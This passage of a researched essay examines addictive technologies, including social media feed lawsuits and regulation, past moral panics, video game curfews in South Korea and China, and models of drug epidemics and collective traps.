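In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have tried to get around this by suing over design. In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

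The verdict is not final. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. Meta has also said it will appeal a $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury imposed the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

Later cases have mostly ended in settlements. In July a Florida teenager dropped his case days before trial, when Meta was the only defendant left (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). A trial over claims by 29 states began in August and ended within days. Meta agreed to pay $16.68 billion (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*). The deal settled claims by 47 states and committed Meta to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17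 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In October Meta settled with another teenager partway through a trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*).

The settlement with the states equaled about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it matters far more to the company than any single verdict. But it leaves open whether Section 230 protects infinite scroll. If appeals courts decide that infinite scroll is inseparable from the posts it displays, Section 230 could protect it, and thousands of similar lawsuits would become much weaker.

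State legislatures have targeted the design more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term means a feed that selects posts using data about the user, so a chronological feed of accounts the user follows is still legal, even if it scrolls endlessly. The act also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which her office proposed in September 2025.

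California passed a similar law in 2024, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in 2025. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter one. It bars platforms from giving under-16s "addictive features", including algorithmic recommendations and videos that play automatically, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Ban On 'Addictive' Social Media Features* (2026).

### Australia's under-16 rule

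Australia restricted accounts instead of features. Parliament passed a law on 29 November 2024 that requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the rule covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. One justification for the law, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), was a government-commissioned study in which about 70 percent of the 10- to 15-year-olds using social media had seen harmful content.

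The regulator is also measuring the results. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and again about three months after.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
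| Said children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's account ownership fell by about a fifth, and their use fell by about a twentieth. The largest drop in accounts was on YouTube, which children can watch without one. Losing a YouTube account changes less than it seems to, because a child without one still gets autoplay and endless videos.

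Most children who kept their accounts didn't need an elaborate workaround. Half said a platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said a platform had estimated their age wrongly. About 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. Children also used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent.

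The survey had no comparison group. The children were also several months older the second time, and social media use normally rises with age, so the rule may have prevented some growth that the figures don't show. A separate study of 408 adolescents, published in the *British Medical Journal*, allows a rough comparison with teenagers over 16, whom the rule doesn't affect. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. But daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those over 16, which suggests the rule had a small effect on the older children it covers. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds didn't change.

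Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their well-being. We can learn almost nothing from this about whether feeds harm adolescents, because most of the children were still using them. Haidt's argument about a whole age group leaving together remains untested for the same reason. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that is following Australian adolescents over four rounds of surveys, but the study will have the same difficulty unless compliance improves.

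The government has responded by trying to make the platforms comply. In June it said it was considering a stronger law, and in October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). To win penalties, the regulator must prove which reasonable steps each platform could have taken but didn't, which eSafety (2026) says requires complex investigations. The maximum fine is 49.5 million Australian dollars, about an hour and a half of Meta's revenue.

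The High Court could also strike down the rule. In November it heard two constitutional challenges, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group. Both argue that the rule interferes with political communication (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

### Europe and the legal meaning of addictive design

The EU's existing Digital Services Act may cover infinite scroll. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to users' health. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommendation system. In July it issued similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. It told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default or risk a fine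 of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, about $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer, and they don't yet oblige it to change anything.

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, the KIDS Act in September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. The term broadly refers to features that prolong use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and streaks. The KIDS Act concerns children and deals with how platforms check ages. The Digital Fairness Act covers consumers of all ages and includes a provision on AI that simulates relationships.

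Making addictive design a legal category would change what a regulator has to prove. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must argue that a feature creates a risk and that the platform did too little about it. Under the Digital Fairness Act, breaking one of the specific new duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The Commission could investigate some widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The act would apply twelve months after entering into force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it and may change it considerably.

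The Commission's proposal would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This is weaker than what the Commission asked of Meta in July, when it wanted the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much to users. The objection is strong because people who scroll more than they want to are badly placed to look for a setting. But participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut their use by 16 percent with limits they set themselves, so an easily found off switch would probably help some people. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal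 but think parts of it need clearer drafting.

France tried to act sooner, passing a law in July 2023 that required platforms to get a parent's consent before letting under-15s open accounts. The law never took effect, because the European Commission objected that it conflicted with EU rules. France has since joined Spain, Greece and other countries in pursuing age limits modelled on Australia's.

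| Measure | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks created by large platforms | In force; findings against TikTok and Meta issued as preliminary |
| Australia's minimum age | Accounts of under-16s | In force since December 2025; challenged in the High Court |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds for under-18s | Signed in 2024; starts 180 days after final rules |
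| California's 2026 law | Recommendations and autoplay for under-16s | Signed in September 2026 |
| France's 2023 law | Accounts of under-15s without a parent's consent | Passed but never took effect |
| EU KIDS Act | Children's use, including age checks | Proposal |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative and addictive design, all ages | Proposal |

### Phone-free schools and delayed smartphones

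Parents began organising before most of these laws existed. In 2017 a group in Texas started Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give children a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. In 2023 parents' associations at eight primary schools in Greystones, Ireland, agreed to keep their children off smartphones until secondary school. A British campaign, Smartphone Free Childhood, grew out of a WhatsApp group in early 2024.

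Phone-free schools are a less clear example of custom coming first, because law and custom have developed together. Many schools had restricted phones on their own for years, but France made restrictions national law in 2018, and in 2023 Florida became the first American state to require them during lessons. UNESCO counted 79 education systems with some kind of ban by the end of 2024.

It isn't clear that school phone bans reduce use overall. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools that banned phones used them less during the school day, but they didn't spend less time on phones or social media over the week, and their mental well-being was no better. The researchers didn't assign the policies at random, so schools with worse problems may have been more likely to ban phones.

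The Australian survey gives the best evidence on the order of events, and it shows that disapproval came before the law. Before the law took effect, 68.6 percent of parents supported it at least somewhat, and three months later the figure was almost the same. But beliefs about what other families do changed afterwards. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. The share of children who believed that most others their age used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by about 4. Attitudes to smoking in the United States changed in a similar order. If the Australian change lasts, the law may do more by changing what children think is normal than by closing accounts.

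### Six dates for the infinite-scroll feed

| | Infinite-scroll feeds |
|---|---|
| First sale | 2006 |
| Mass use | about 2012 |
| First public alarm | 2017 |
| First binding rule | 2022 |
| Peak use | |
| Lasting decline | |

The first date is the year of Raskin's design, because feeds are free and have no first sale to date from. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012. Critics had complained about the platforms earlier, but the complaint became common in 2017. That year, the psychologist Jean Twenge asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation, and Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, said that the company's founders had knowingly exploited a vulnerability in human psychology.

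The first binding rule took effect in China in March 2022. It prohibits recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction and requires companies to let people turn recommendations off. Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The first national rule that shut children out of these platforms came in 2025.

Social media use may have peaked in 2022. In surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries by the research company GWI, reported by the *Financial Times* in October 2025, time spent on social media fell by almost 10 percent between that year and the end of 2024. The fall was largest among young people, though North America was an exception. Two years is too short to count as a lasting decline, since American cigarette consumption also dipped in 1964 and then fluctuated for almost a decade. The blank entries aren't unusual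 at this stage, because feeds came into mass use only about 14 years ago, and gin and whiskey took about 30 years to go from mass use to lasting decline. If TikTok's endless recommended video counts as a new product, as virtual roulette did in British betting shops, its mass use began only around 2020.

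## Telling adaptation from a false alarm

Gin, cigarettes and slot machines all seriously harmed some of their users, which is partly why historians still write about them. A history based only on such cases leaves out products that people feared just as much but that proved mostly harmless, so it makes public alarm look like a better guide to danger than it is.

Lists of false alarms can mislead too. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collects 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting to a minor or imaginary risk. As the title suggests, some of those accusations were mistaken. Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias, because people mainly remember an ignored warning when it turned out to be right.

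### Three reasons why concern fades

Concern about a technology can fade because society adapted and the harm fell, because the harm was never large, or because people stopped noticing harm that continued. All three look much the same afterwards, because newspapers no longer cover the subject and the old warnings seem dated. To tell them apart, a historian needs separate evidence on use, harm and concern.

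| | Use | Harm | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Falls, or moves to accepted times and places | Rises, then falls | Fades after harm falls |
| False alarm | Often stays high or grows | Low throughout | Fades with no change in harm |
| Fading attention | Stays high or grows | Stays high or grows | Fades anyway |

In the United States, public concern about cigarettes faded decades before society adapted to them. States repealed their cigarette bans in the 1920s while smoking was spreading, and an observer in 1930 might have concluded that the earlier alarm had been foolish. The lasting decline in smoking came more than forty years later.

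Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, found that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. They make no claim about whether any particular technology is harmful, so their result applies equally to novels and cigarettes. Concern will therefore tend to fade as generations replace each other, whether or not the harm does.

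### Novels

*The Media's First Moral Panic*, in History Today, recounts how eighteenth-century commentators across Europe diagnosed "reading fever" and "reading mania" among the young. British critics of novels sounded much like the critics of gin. *This Pestiferous Reading* (Kelly, 1985) quotes a 1792 book that blamed novels for prostitution, adultery and elopements. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine told the supposedly true story of a young businessman who read novels until he went bankrupt. Two weeks later it compared reading too many novels to drinking too much liquor.

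The most serious charge was that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) had caused an epidemic of suicides. Newspapers linked some deaths to the book, sometimes because a copy lay nearby. But no reliable suicide statistics exist for the period, so nobody can say whether suicides increased.

Disapproval of novels began to ease with the success of Walter Scott, whose work even conservative critics could admire. The episode is better explained as a false alarm than as adaptation. Respectable authors had improved the product, which could count as adaptation, but novel reading kept growing, and if novels had been anything like spirits, the harm should have grown too.

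Part of the dispute was about values rather than measurable harm. Kelly argues that middle-class critics feared the spread of aristocratic values, and quotes a complaint from 1793 that a tailor's daughter now talked of "swains and sentiments". No evidence could have settled whether that was bad, so this kind of alarm ends when people's values change.

### Comics

In 1953 American publishers sold 6.5 comic books for every person in the country, and more than 90 percent of children read them, according to the University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* Teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges had been complaining about comics since the 1940s. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham used his own case studies to argue in *Seduction of the Innocent* that comics contributed to delinquency. The Senate held televised hearings the same year.

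The publishers responded with the Comics Code, a strict set of rules for their own industry. The code nearly wiped out crime and horror comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), an article from CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship. Judged only by the dates of the alarm, the code and the fall in sales, this would be one of the fastest adaptations on record.

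The main evidence that comics harmed children was unsound. Wertham's papers became widely available in 2010, and Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with his book. A 15-year-old called Carlisle appears in the book as what seem to be five different boys, and Wertham left out his remark that he had learned about robbery from films. Wertham also blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home.

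Tilley's discovery removes much of the reason for believing that comics did harm. It doesn't prove that they were harmless, because a claim can be true even if someone invented evidence for it. The restrictions also didn't solve the problem that had justified them. Orben points out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that adolescent aggression remained a major problem and that people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

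### Television

Television is harder to classify. The American alarm was mainly about violence, and a government task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violence in society. Orben notes that good studies had already suggested otherwise. One, published in 1961, found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives.

In 1934 American children spent about 10 hours a week on all media, and fifty years later they spent nearly 15 on television alone. Concern about television then declined, largely because people began to worry about newer technologies instead. The fear of violence was probably exaggerated, but the decline in concern doesn't show whether television reduced children's sleep or exercise. Television therefore looks like a false alarm about violence, though people may simply have stopped paying attention to its other possible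 harms.

### Orben's cycle

Similar alarms have greeted so many media that researchers have looked for a common mechanism. Sociologists call a rapid rise in concern about a supposed threat to society's values a moral panic, a term Stanley Cohen developed in 1972. Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, argues that the reaction to novels had all the key elements of one. Orben thinks the concept explains how a panic starts but not why it keeps recurring, so she adds the parts that politicians and scientists play. She names her model after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages:

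1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. People assume that it affects every child in the same way, and connect it with whatever trend already worries them, such as delinquency or depression.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by standing up to the industry, but leave it to scientists to find solutions. Funding and prestige draw researchers to the subject.
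3. **Wheel reinvention.** The researchers have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies. They begin by asking whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children, which content, and whether troubled children simply use it more.
4. **No progress and a new panic.** The answers come too slowly to guide policy. Another technology arrives, concern moves to it, and the research starts again.

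Orben opens with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Preston compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking, but many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays.

The model convincingly explains why the same research keeps starting over. But we can't use it to judge whether a given technology is harmful, because a society could go through all four stages with a dangerous product. Some psychologists draw a stronger conclusion. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, argues that history has repeatedly shown early concerns to be exaggerated and then inaccurate.

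That conclusion depends on which past cases one looks at. The early warning that cigarettes had ruined Spain was as silly as any warning about novels, yet cigarettes went on to kill enormous numbers of people. Lists of past panics usually omit such cases, because nobody calls an alarm a panic once it has proved right. A history of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence about a new product, but it can't replace that evidence.

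Orben also accepts that some alarms can be justified. She writes that societies need to spot harmful technologies quickly, and that even if none has yet appeared, one eventually will. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a co-author argue in a later report that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account.

### Video games in South Korea

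Video games are a useful test because two governments limited children's play and researchers measured what happened. From 20 November 2011, South Korea required companies to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m.

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 244,000 survey responses from 2011 to 2015, using adolescents aged 16 and over as a comparison group. In 2012 daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more among the younger group than among the older. By 2014 the difference was no longer significant. The policy did not change internet addiction or hours of sleep.

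Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, looked only at 2011 and 2012 and found slightly better results. Sleep rose by 1.5 minutes, and the predicted probability of internet addiction fell by 0.7 percentage points. Both studies measured internet use in general, so they could have missed a larger change among the few children who played late at night.

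Korea's ban on night-time gaming by under-16s ended on 1 January 2022. *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (Bahk, 2021) reports that ministries considered it outdated and said it was having no positive effect. It had never covered mobile games, and adolescents could also spend the night on YouTube or social networks. *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains* (Han, 2021) reports that the final pressure to end the ban came from teenagers, who protested when Microsoft announced that it would apply the ban to under-16s' Minecraft accounts. Parents can still ask the larger game companies to block games at times the parents choose.

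### Video games in China

China went much further. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it restricted their play to between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

The largest study, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that the 2019 rule worked. It used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play by about 2.4 billion player profiles in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, the share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77 percent before the rule to 0.88 percent after it.

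The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds as important, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.14. Several countries without such a rule had larger increases, so it would be wrong to say the policy backfired. A separate analysis of 10,000 regular players also found no reduction.

However, the study could hardly have detected an effect on minors even if the rule had worked. The records don't include players' ages, and the Chinese company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and every one of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. That drop is less than half as large as the observed increase. Unity's data also come mostly from smaller developers, which may have enforced the rule less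 strictly than Tencent did. The study shows that heavy play didn't fall overall in this part of the market, but it provides little evidence about children.

Zendle and colleagues found no overall fall after the 2021 rule either, but studies of minors found one. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national survey to compare high school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the rule. Minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth, relative to the older students. The share of minors who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58 percent.

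For *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 younger children, averaging almost 11 years old. The children reported playing 44 minutes a day after the rule, down from 60, and 93.6 percent said they complied with it. Children may not admit to breaking a national rule, and Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account. Still, Wang's comparison with older students makes it likely the 2021 rule did reduce play.

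Wang found that the extra time brought no measurable improvement in the students' study effort, grades or health, and their reported well-being fell slightly. If gaming had been seriously harming most of these students, a reduction this large should have produced some benefit within a year. Exam records from one Chinese city offer weak evidence of a benefit, because scores in some schools fell slightly among students who had turned 18 and could play freely again.

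Other evidence also suggests that playing time does the average player little harm. A study in the University of Oxford's research archive followed 703 American adults through more than 140,000 hours of play on the Nintendo Switch and found that time spent playing over the previous two weeks didn't predict well-being. The participants were casual players, though, and the study couldn't rule out an effect.

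Wang also describes research on Chinese college students with randomly assigned roommates, in which heavier use of apps, including games, lowered grades and starting wages. The World Health Organization has recognised gaming disorder as a diagnosis since 2019, although some researchers think heavy play is usually a symptom of other problems. The alarm over video games was probably justified for only a minority of players.

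### Signs to look for at the time

One of the best early signs of a real problem is that users want to stop. Smokers went to the Anti-Cigarette League's clinics decades before the lung cancer studies, whereas about 200 children wrote to the Senate subcommittee to defend their comics. Such letters don't prove a false alarm, since plenty of smokers defended cigarettes too. An observer's use of the word "addicted" is weaker evidence still, as Preston's use of it for radio listeners shows. The most convincing evidence is that people restrict their own use, for example by setting time limits on their phones.

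Hours of use are a poor substitute for this evidence. Zendle and colleagues cite interviews in which players felt their gaming was a disorder when it interfered with what they wanted to be and do. Dedicated esports players could play for long hours without feeling that way.

Dose-response evidence, which shows harm rising with use, is harder to get but more informative. The gap in lung cancer deaths between heavy smokers and nonsmokers was too large to blame on smokers' other habits. A small difference may arise because unhappy people use the product more. Finding no difference is reassuring only about harms that appear quickly, such as lost sleep or gambling debts. A careful study of cigarettes and lung cancer in 1920 might well have found no link, because the disease develops slowly.

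Harm to third parties matters because they are hurt by a product they didn't choose to use. Critics nearly always allege such harm, so the allegation is weak evidence until somebody counts the cases and compares users with similar people who don't use the product. The evidence that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer met that standard, unlike the claims that novels caused elopements and comics caused delinquency.

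It also helps to ask whether other people can check the evidence. Wertham's book had no citations, and more than fifty years passed before outsiders could compare it with his notes. By contrast, the case against cigarettes in 1950 rested on several published studies, which readers could compare with one another.

A few good signs that an alarm is right can outweigh a long history of false alarms. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 alarms are right, and that a sign appears in 80 percent of real cases and 20 percent of false ones. It appears in 16 real cases and 16 false ones, so finding it raises the chance that an alarm is right from 20 to 50 percent. A second, equally good and independent sign raises it to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and real signs are rarely independent. For infinite-scroll feeds, the evidence that people want to cut down is already strong, but the size of the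 harm to mental health is still in dispute.

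## What makes adaptation slow and what has sped it up

The first people to take up a compulsive technology have few heavy users to learn from, because becoming a heavy user takes time. The historian David Musto, who studied a century of American drug use, argued that drug epidemics end when a new generation has seen enough of the damage to stay away. If he was right, societies adapt slowly partly because the damage takes time to become visible.

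### Learning from heavy users

Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (1999), in *A dynamic model of drug initiation*, turned Musto's idea into an equation for cocaine. They divided users into light and heavy, and assumed that light users spread the drug by introducing friends to it, while heavy users put people off:

new users per year = τ + s × L × exp(−q × H/L)

L is the number of light users and H the number of heavy users. Each year, τ (tau) people start without a user's encouragement, for example out of curiosity. Each light user would recruit s people a year if nothing put those people off, and q measures how strongly heavy users deter others. The last term, exp(−q × H/L), equals 1 when there are no heavy users and falls towards zero as the ratio of heavy to light users rises.

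Behrens and Tragler (2001) explain that the equation uses the ratio of heavy to light users because even a large number of heavy users may go unnoticed among many apparently happy light users. The research group tried about 60 formulas and chose one of the five that best fitted the number of Americans who started using cocaine each year from 1970 to 1991. The published values for cocaine are τ = 50,000, s = 0.61 and q = 7. In the rest of the model, the yearly rates are 16.3 percent for light users quitting, 2.4 percent for light users becoming heavy users, and 6.2 percent for heavy users quitting.

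These rates come from earlier work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Modeling the Demand for Cocaine*, Everingham and Rydell (1994) counted anyone who used cocaine at least weekly as a heavy user, and estimated that heavy users made up 14.6 percent of all users in 1985 and 25.3 percent in 1990. For 1985, H/L is 14.6/85.4, or 0.171, and the deterrent term is exp(−7 × 0.171), or about 0.30, so a thousand light users would recruit about 180 people a year. By 1990, H/L had risen to 0.339 and the deterrent term had fallen to 0.093, so a thousand light users would recruit only about 57.

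The equation probably exaggerates this effect. Moore and Pacula (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics*, cite a survey estimate of 6.2 million cocaine users in 1990. With that number, the equation gives roughly 310,000 new users a year, whereas Everingham and Rydell estimate that there were about a million a year in the early 1990s.

The model is more useful for showing why the speed of progression to heavy use matters. The table assumes a drug that starts with only light users, leaves out τ, keeps the other cocaine values, and varies the rate at which light users become heavy users.

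| Light users becoming heavy, per year | Time until light use stops growing | Growth in light use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | about 4 years | about 2-fold |
| 2.4% (cocaine) | about 19 years | about 18-fold |
| 1.2% | never | no limit |

Halving the rate from 4.8 to 2.4 percent makes the delay more than four times as long. While a drug is spreading quickly, new light users arrive faster than earlier ones become heavy, so heavy users remain a small share even as their number rises. At 1.2 percent, heavy users never become a large enough share to stop the growth. In reality the growth would stop when there was nobody left to start using the drug, but the model has an unlimited supply of non-users.

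A drug that quickly ruins many of its users should therefore frighten people off sooner than one that slowly ruins a few. This fits with societies taking longer to adapt to cigarettes than to gin. Heavy use of a social media feed may be even harder to notice, because someone who has been scrolling for six hours looks much like someone who has just picked up the phone.

Some direct evidence suggests that visible harm deters people. If young people stop taking up a drug, its remaining users should get older, as happened with cocaine. Moore and Pacula report that the average age of people entering treatment for cocaine rose about 0.6 years per calendar year between 1992 and 2002, while the average age for alcohol and other drugs did not change. In Chicago after the Second World War, the number of people starting heroin seems to have been falling before the police response intensified. But rising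 prices or falling supply could also keep young people away, and Moore and Pacula find "little definitive evidence" about why drug epidemics end.

Greater danger can also attract users. When fentanyl, a very powerful opioid, first appeared in American heroin, users were nervous about it, but some later sought it out.

Deterrence also has less effect on people who are already using, so the harm can last a generation after a society has learned its lesson. Everingham and Rydell found that about half of those who tried cocaine were still using it two years later, and about 30 percent after ten years. Heavy use peaked about a decade after the number of new users did. They calculated that even if nobody had started using cocaine after 1992, total consumption would have taken 15 years to halve, and the epidemic would have taken about 30 years to nearly disappear.

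### Forgetting

Behrens and colleagues concluded from the original model that treating heavy users early in an epidemic could be counterproductive, because having fewer heavy users would hide the drug's risks from people who might start. This follows from an unrealistic assumption that heavy users stop deterring others the moment they quit or die. In practice, an overdose death may deter people for years.

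Later versions therefore include memory. One replaces the current number of heavy users with a fading memory of everyone who has ever used heavily. Another counts years of heavy use instead of people, since someone addicted for a decade leaves a stronger impression than someone addicted for a month. Behrens and Tragler report that treating heavy users is then no longer counterproductive, provided that society continues to remember the harm.

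An epidemic can return if the memory of a drug's dangers fades, which Musto thought took about two generations. In *Why present-oriented societies undergo cycles of drug epidemics*, Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (2002) model this forgetting together with a government that chooses how much to spend on treatment. In their model, repeated epidemics are less likely when bad memories deter people more strongly. But a government that cares mainly about the near future may find it optimal, by its own standards, to let the problem come back.

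American cocaine use did come back. Cocaine went on sale widely in the 1880s, partly as a supposedly safe treatment for opioid addiction. In 1910 President Taft called it the most appalling habit-forming drug in the country. Use declined in the 1920s and 1930s after federal restrictions, but was spreading again by the 1970s. In *High and Low Frequency Oscillations in Drug Epidemics* (2005), Caulkins, Gragnani and colleagues show that an extended version of the model can produce cycles about as long as the gap between the American peaks of around 1910 and 1980.

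Two peaks are not much evidence for a cycle, though. With slightly different values, the same model produces a single epidemic that settles at a steady level. Forgetting may have made people more willing to try cocaine, but greater supply is another explanation, because Colombian cartels began shipping large amounts of powder cocaine to the United States in the 1970s.

Customs and laws can protect people who have no memory of the damage. Age limits on cigarette sales, for example, can protect teenagers who have never seen anyone die of lung cancer. But people who have forgotten the reason for a rule are more likely to repeal it, especially if somebody stands to make money from the repeal.

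### Revenue

Governments that tax or sell a compulsive product have a financial reason to hesitate before restricting it. Parliament relaxed the gin laws in 1743 to pay for a war, and American states legalised slot machines during a recession. In the early 1880s opium supplied roughly a seventh of the revenue of British India, which sold much of the opium to China. Britain agreed to wind down the trade only in 1907, when opium's share of revenue was much smaller.

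Even a measure meant to punish an industry can make the state depend on it. In 1998 American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and agreed to make yearly payments that vary with the number of cigarettes sold. Five years later an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict in a separate case. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states then asked the court to reduce the bond.

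The Chinese government has even closer ties to its cigarette industry. The state tobacco monopoly provides about 7 percent of government revenue. Roughly half of Chinese men smoke, partly because cigarettes are a customary gift and smoking is a large part of male social life. But the monopoly also has a commercial interest in the sales that the health authorities are trying to reduce.

Government revenue doesn't always slow adaptation. A higher cigarette tax reduces smoking by raising the price, and the government can still collect more money because sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. The conflict between raising revenue and reducing use is sharper when the state earns its money from volume, as it does when it takes a share of gambling losses.

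Companies face the conflict more directly, since harmful use may account for much of their income. The American opioid epidemic is a recent example. Purdue Pharma introduced the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it heavily to selected doctors. According to Moore and Pacula, overpromotion of the drug was the main impetus for an epidemic that killed nearly 450,000 people by overdose between 1999 and 2018. Prescribing was still highly concentrated in 2017, when the top 1 percent of prescribers accounted for almost half of all opioid doses. Doctors were supposed to protect patients from drugs like OxyContin, but Purdue's marketing used them to distribute it.

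### Collective traps

A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. It slows adaptation because each person has a good reason to keep using it, even after most have recognised the problem.

Economists usually estimate what a free product is worth to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this can be misleading. A student may demand $50 to leave Instagram mainly because leaving alone would mean missing what everyone else is talking about. The payment then measures both how much the student enjoys Instagram and how unpleasant it is to be the only one without it.

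To separate these, the researchers ran experiments with American college students. They asked how much money the students would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Then they asked about a deactivation that would include other students at the same university, and gave the participants an incentive to answer truthfully by making real payments possible. The 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues gives these averages:

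| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount students would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

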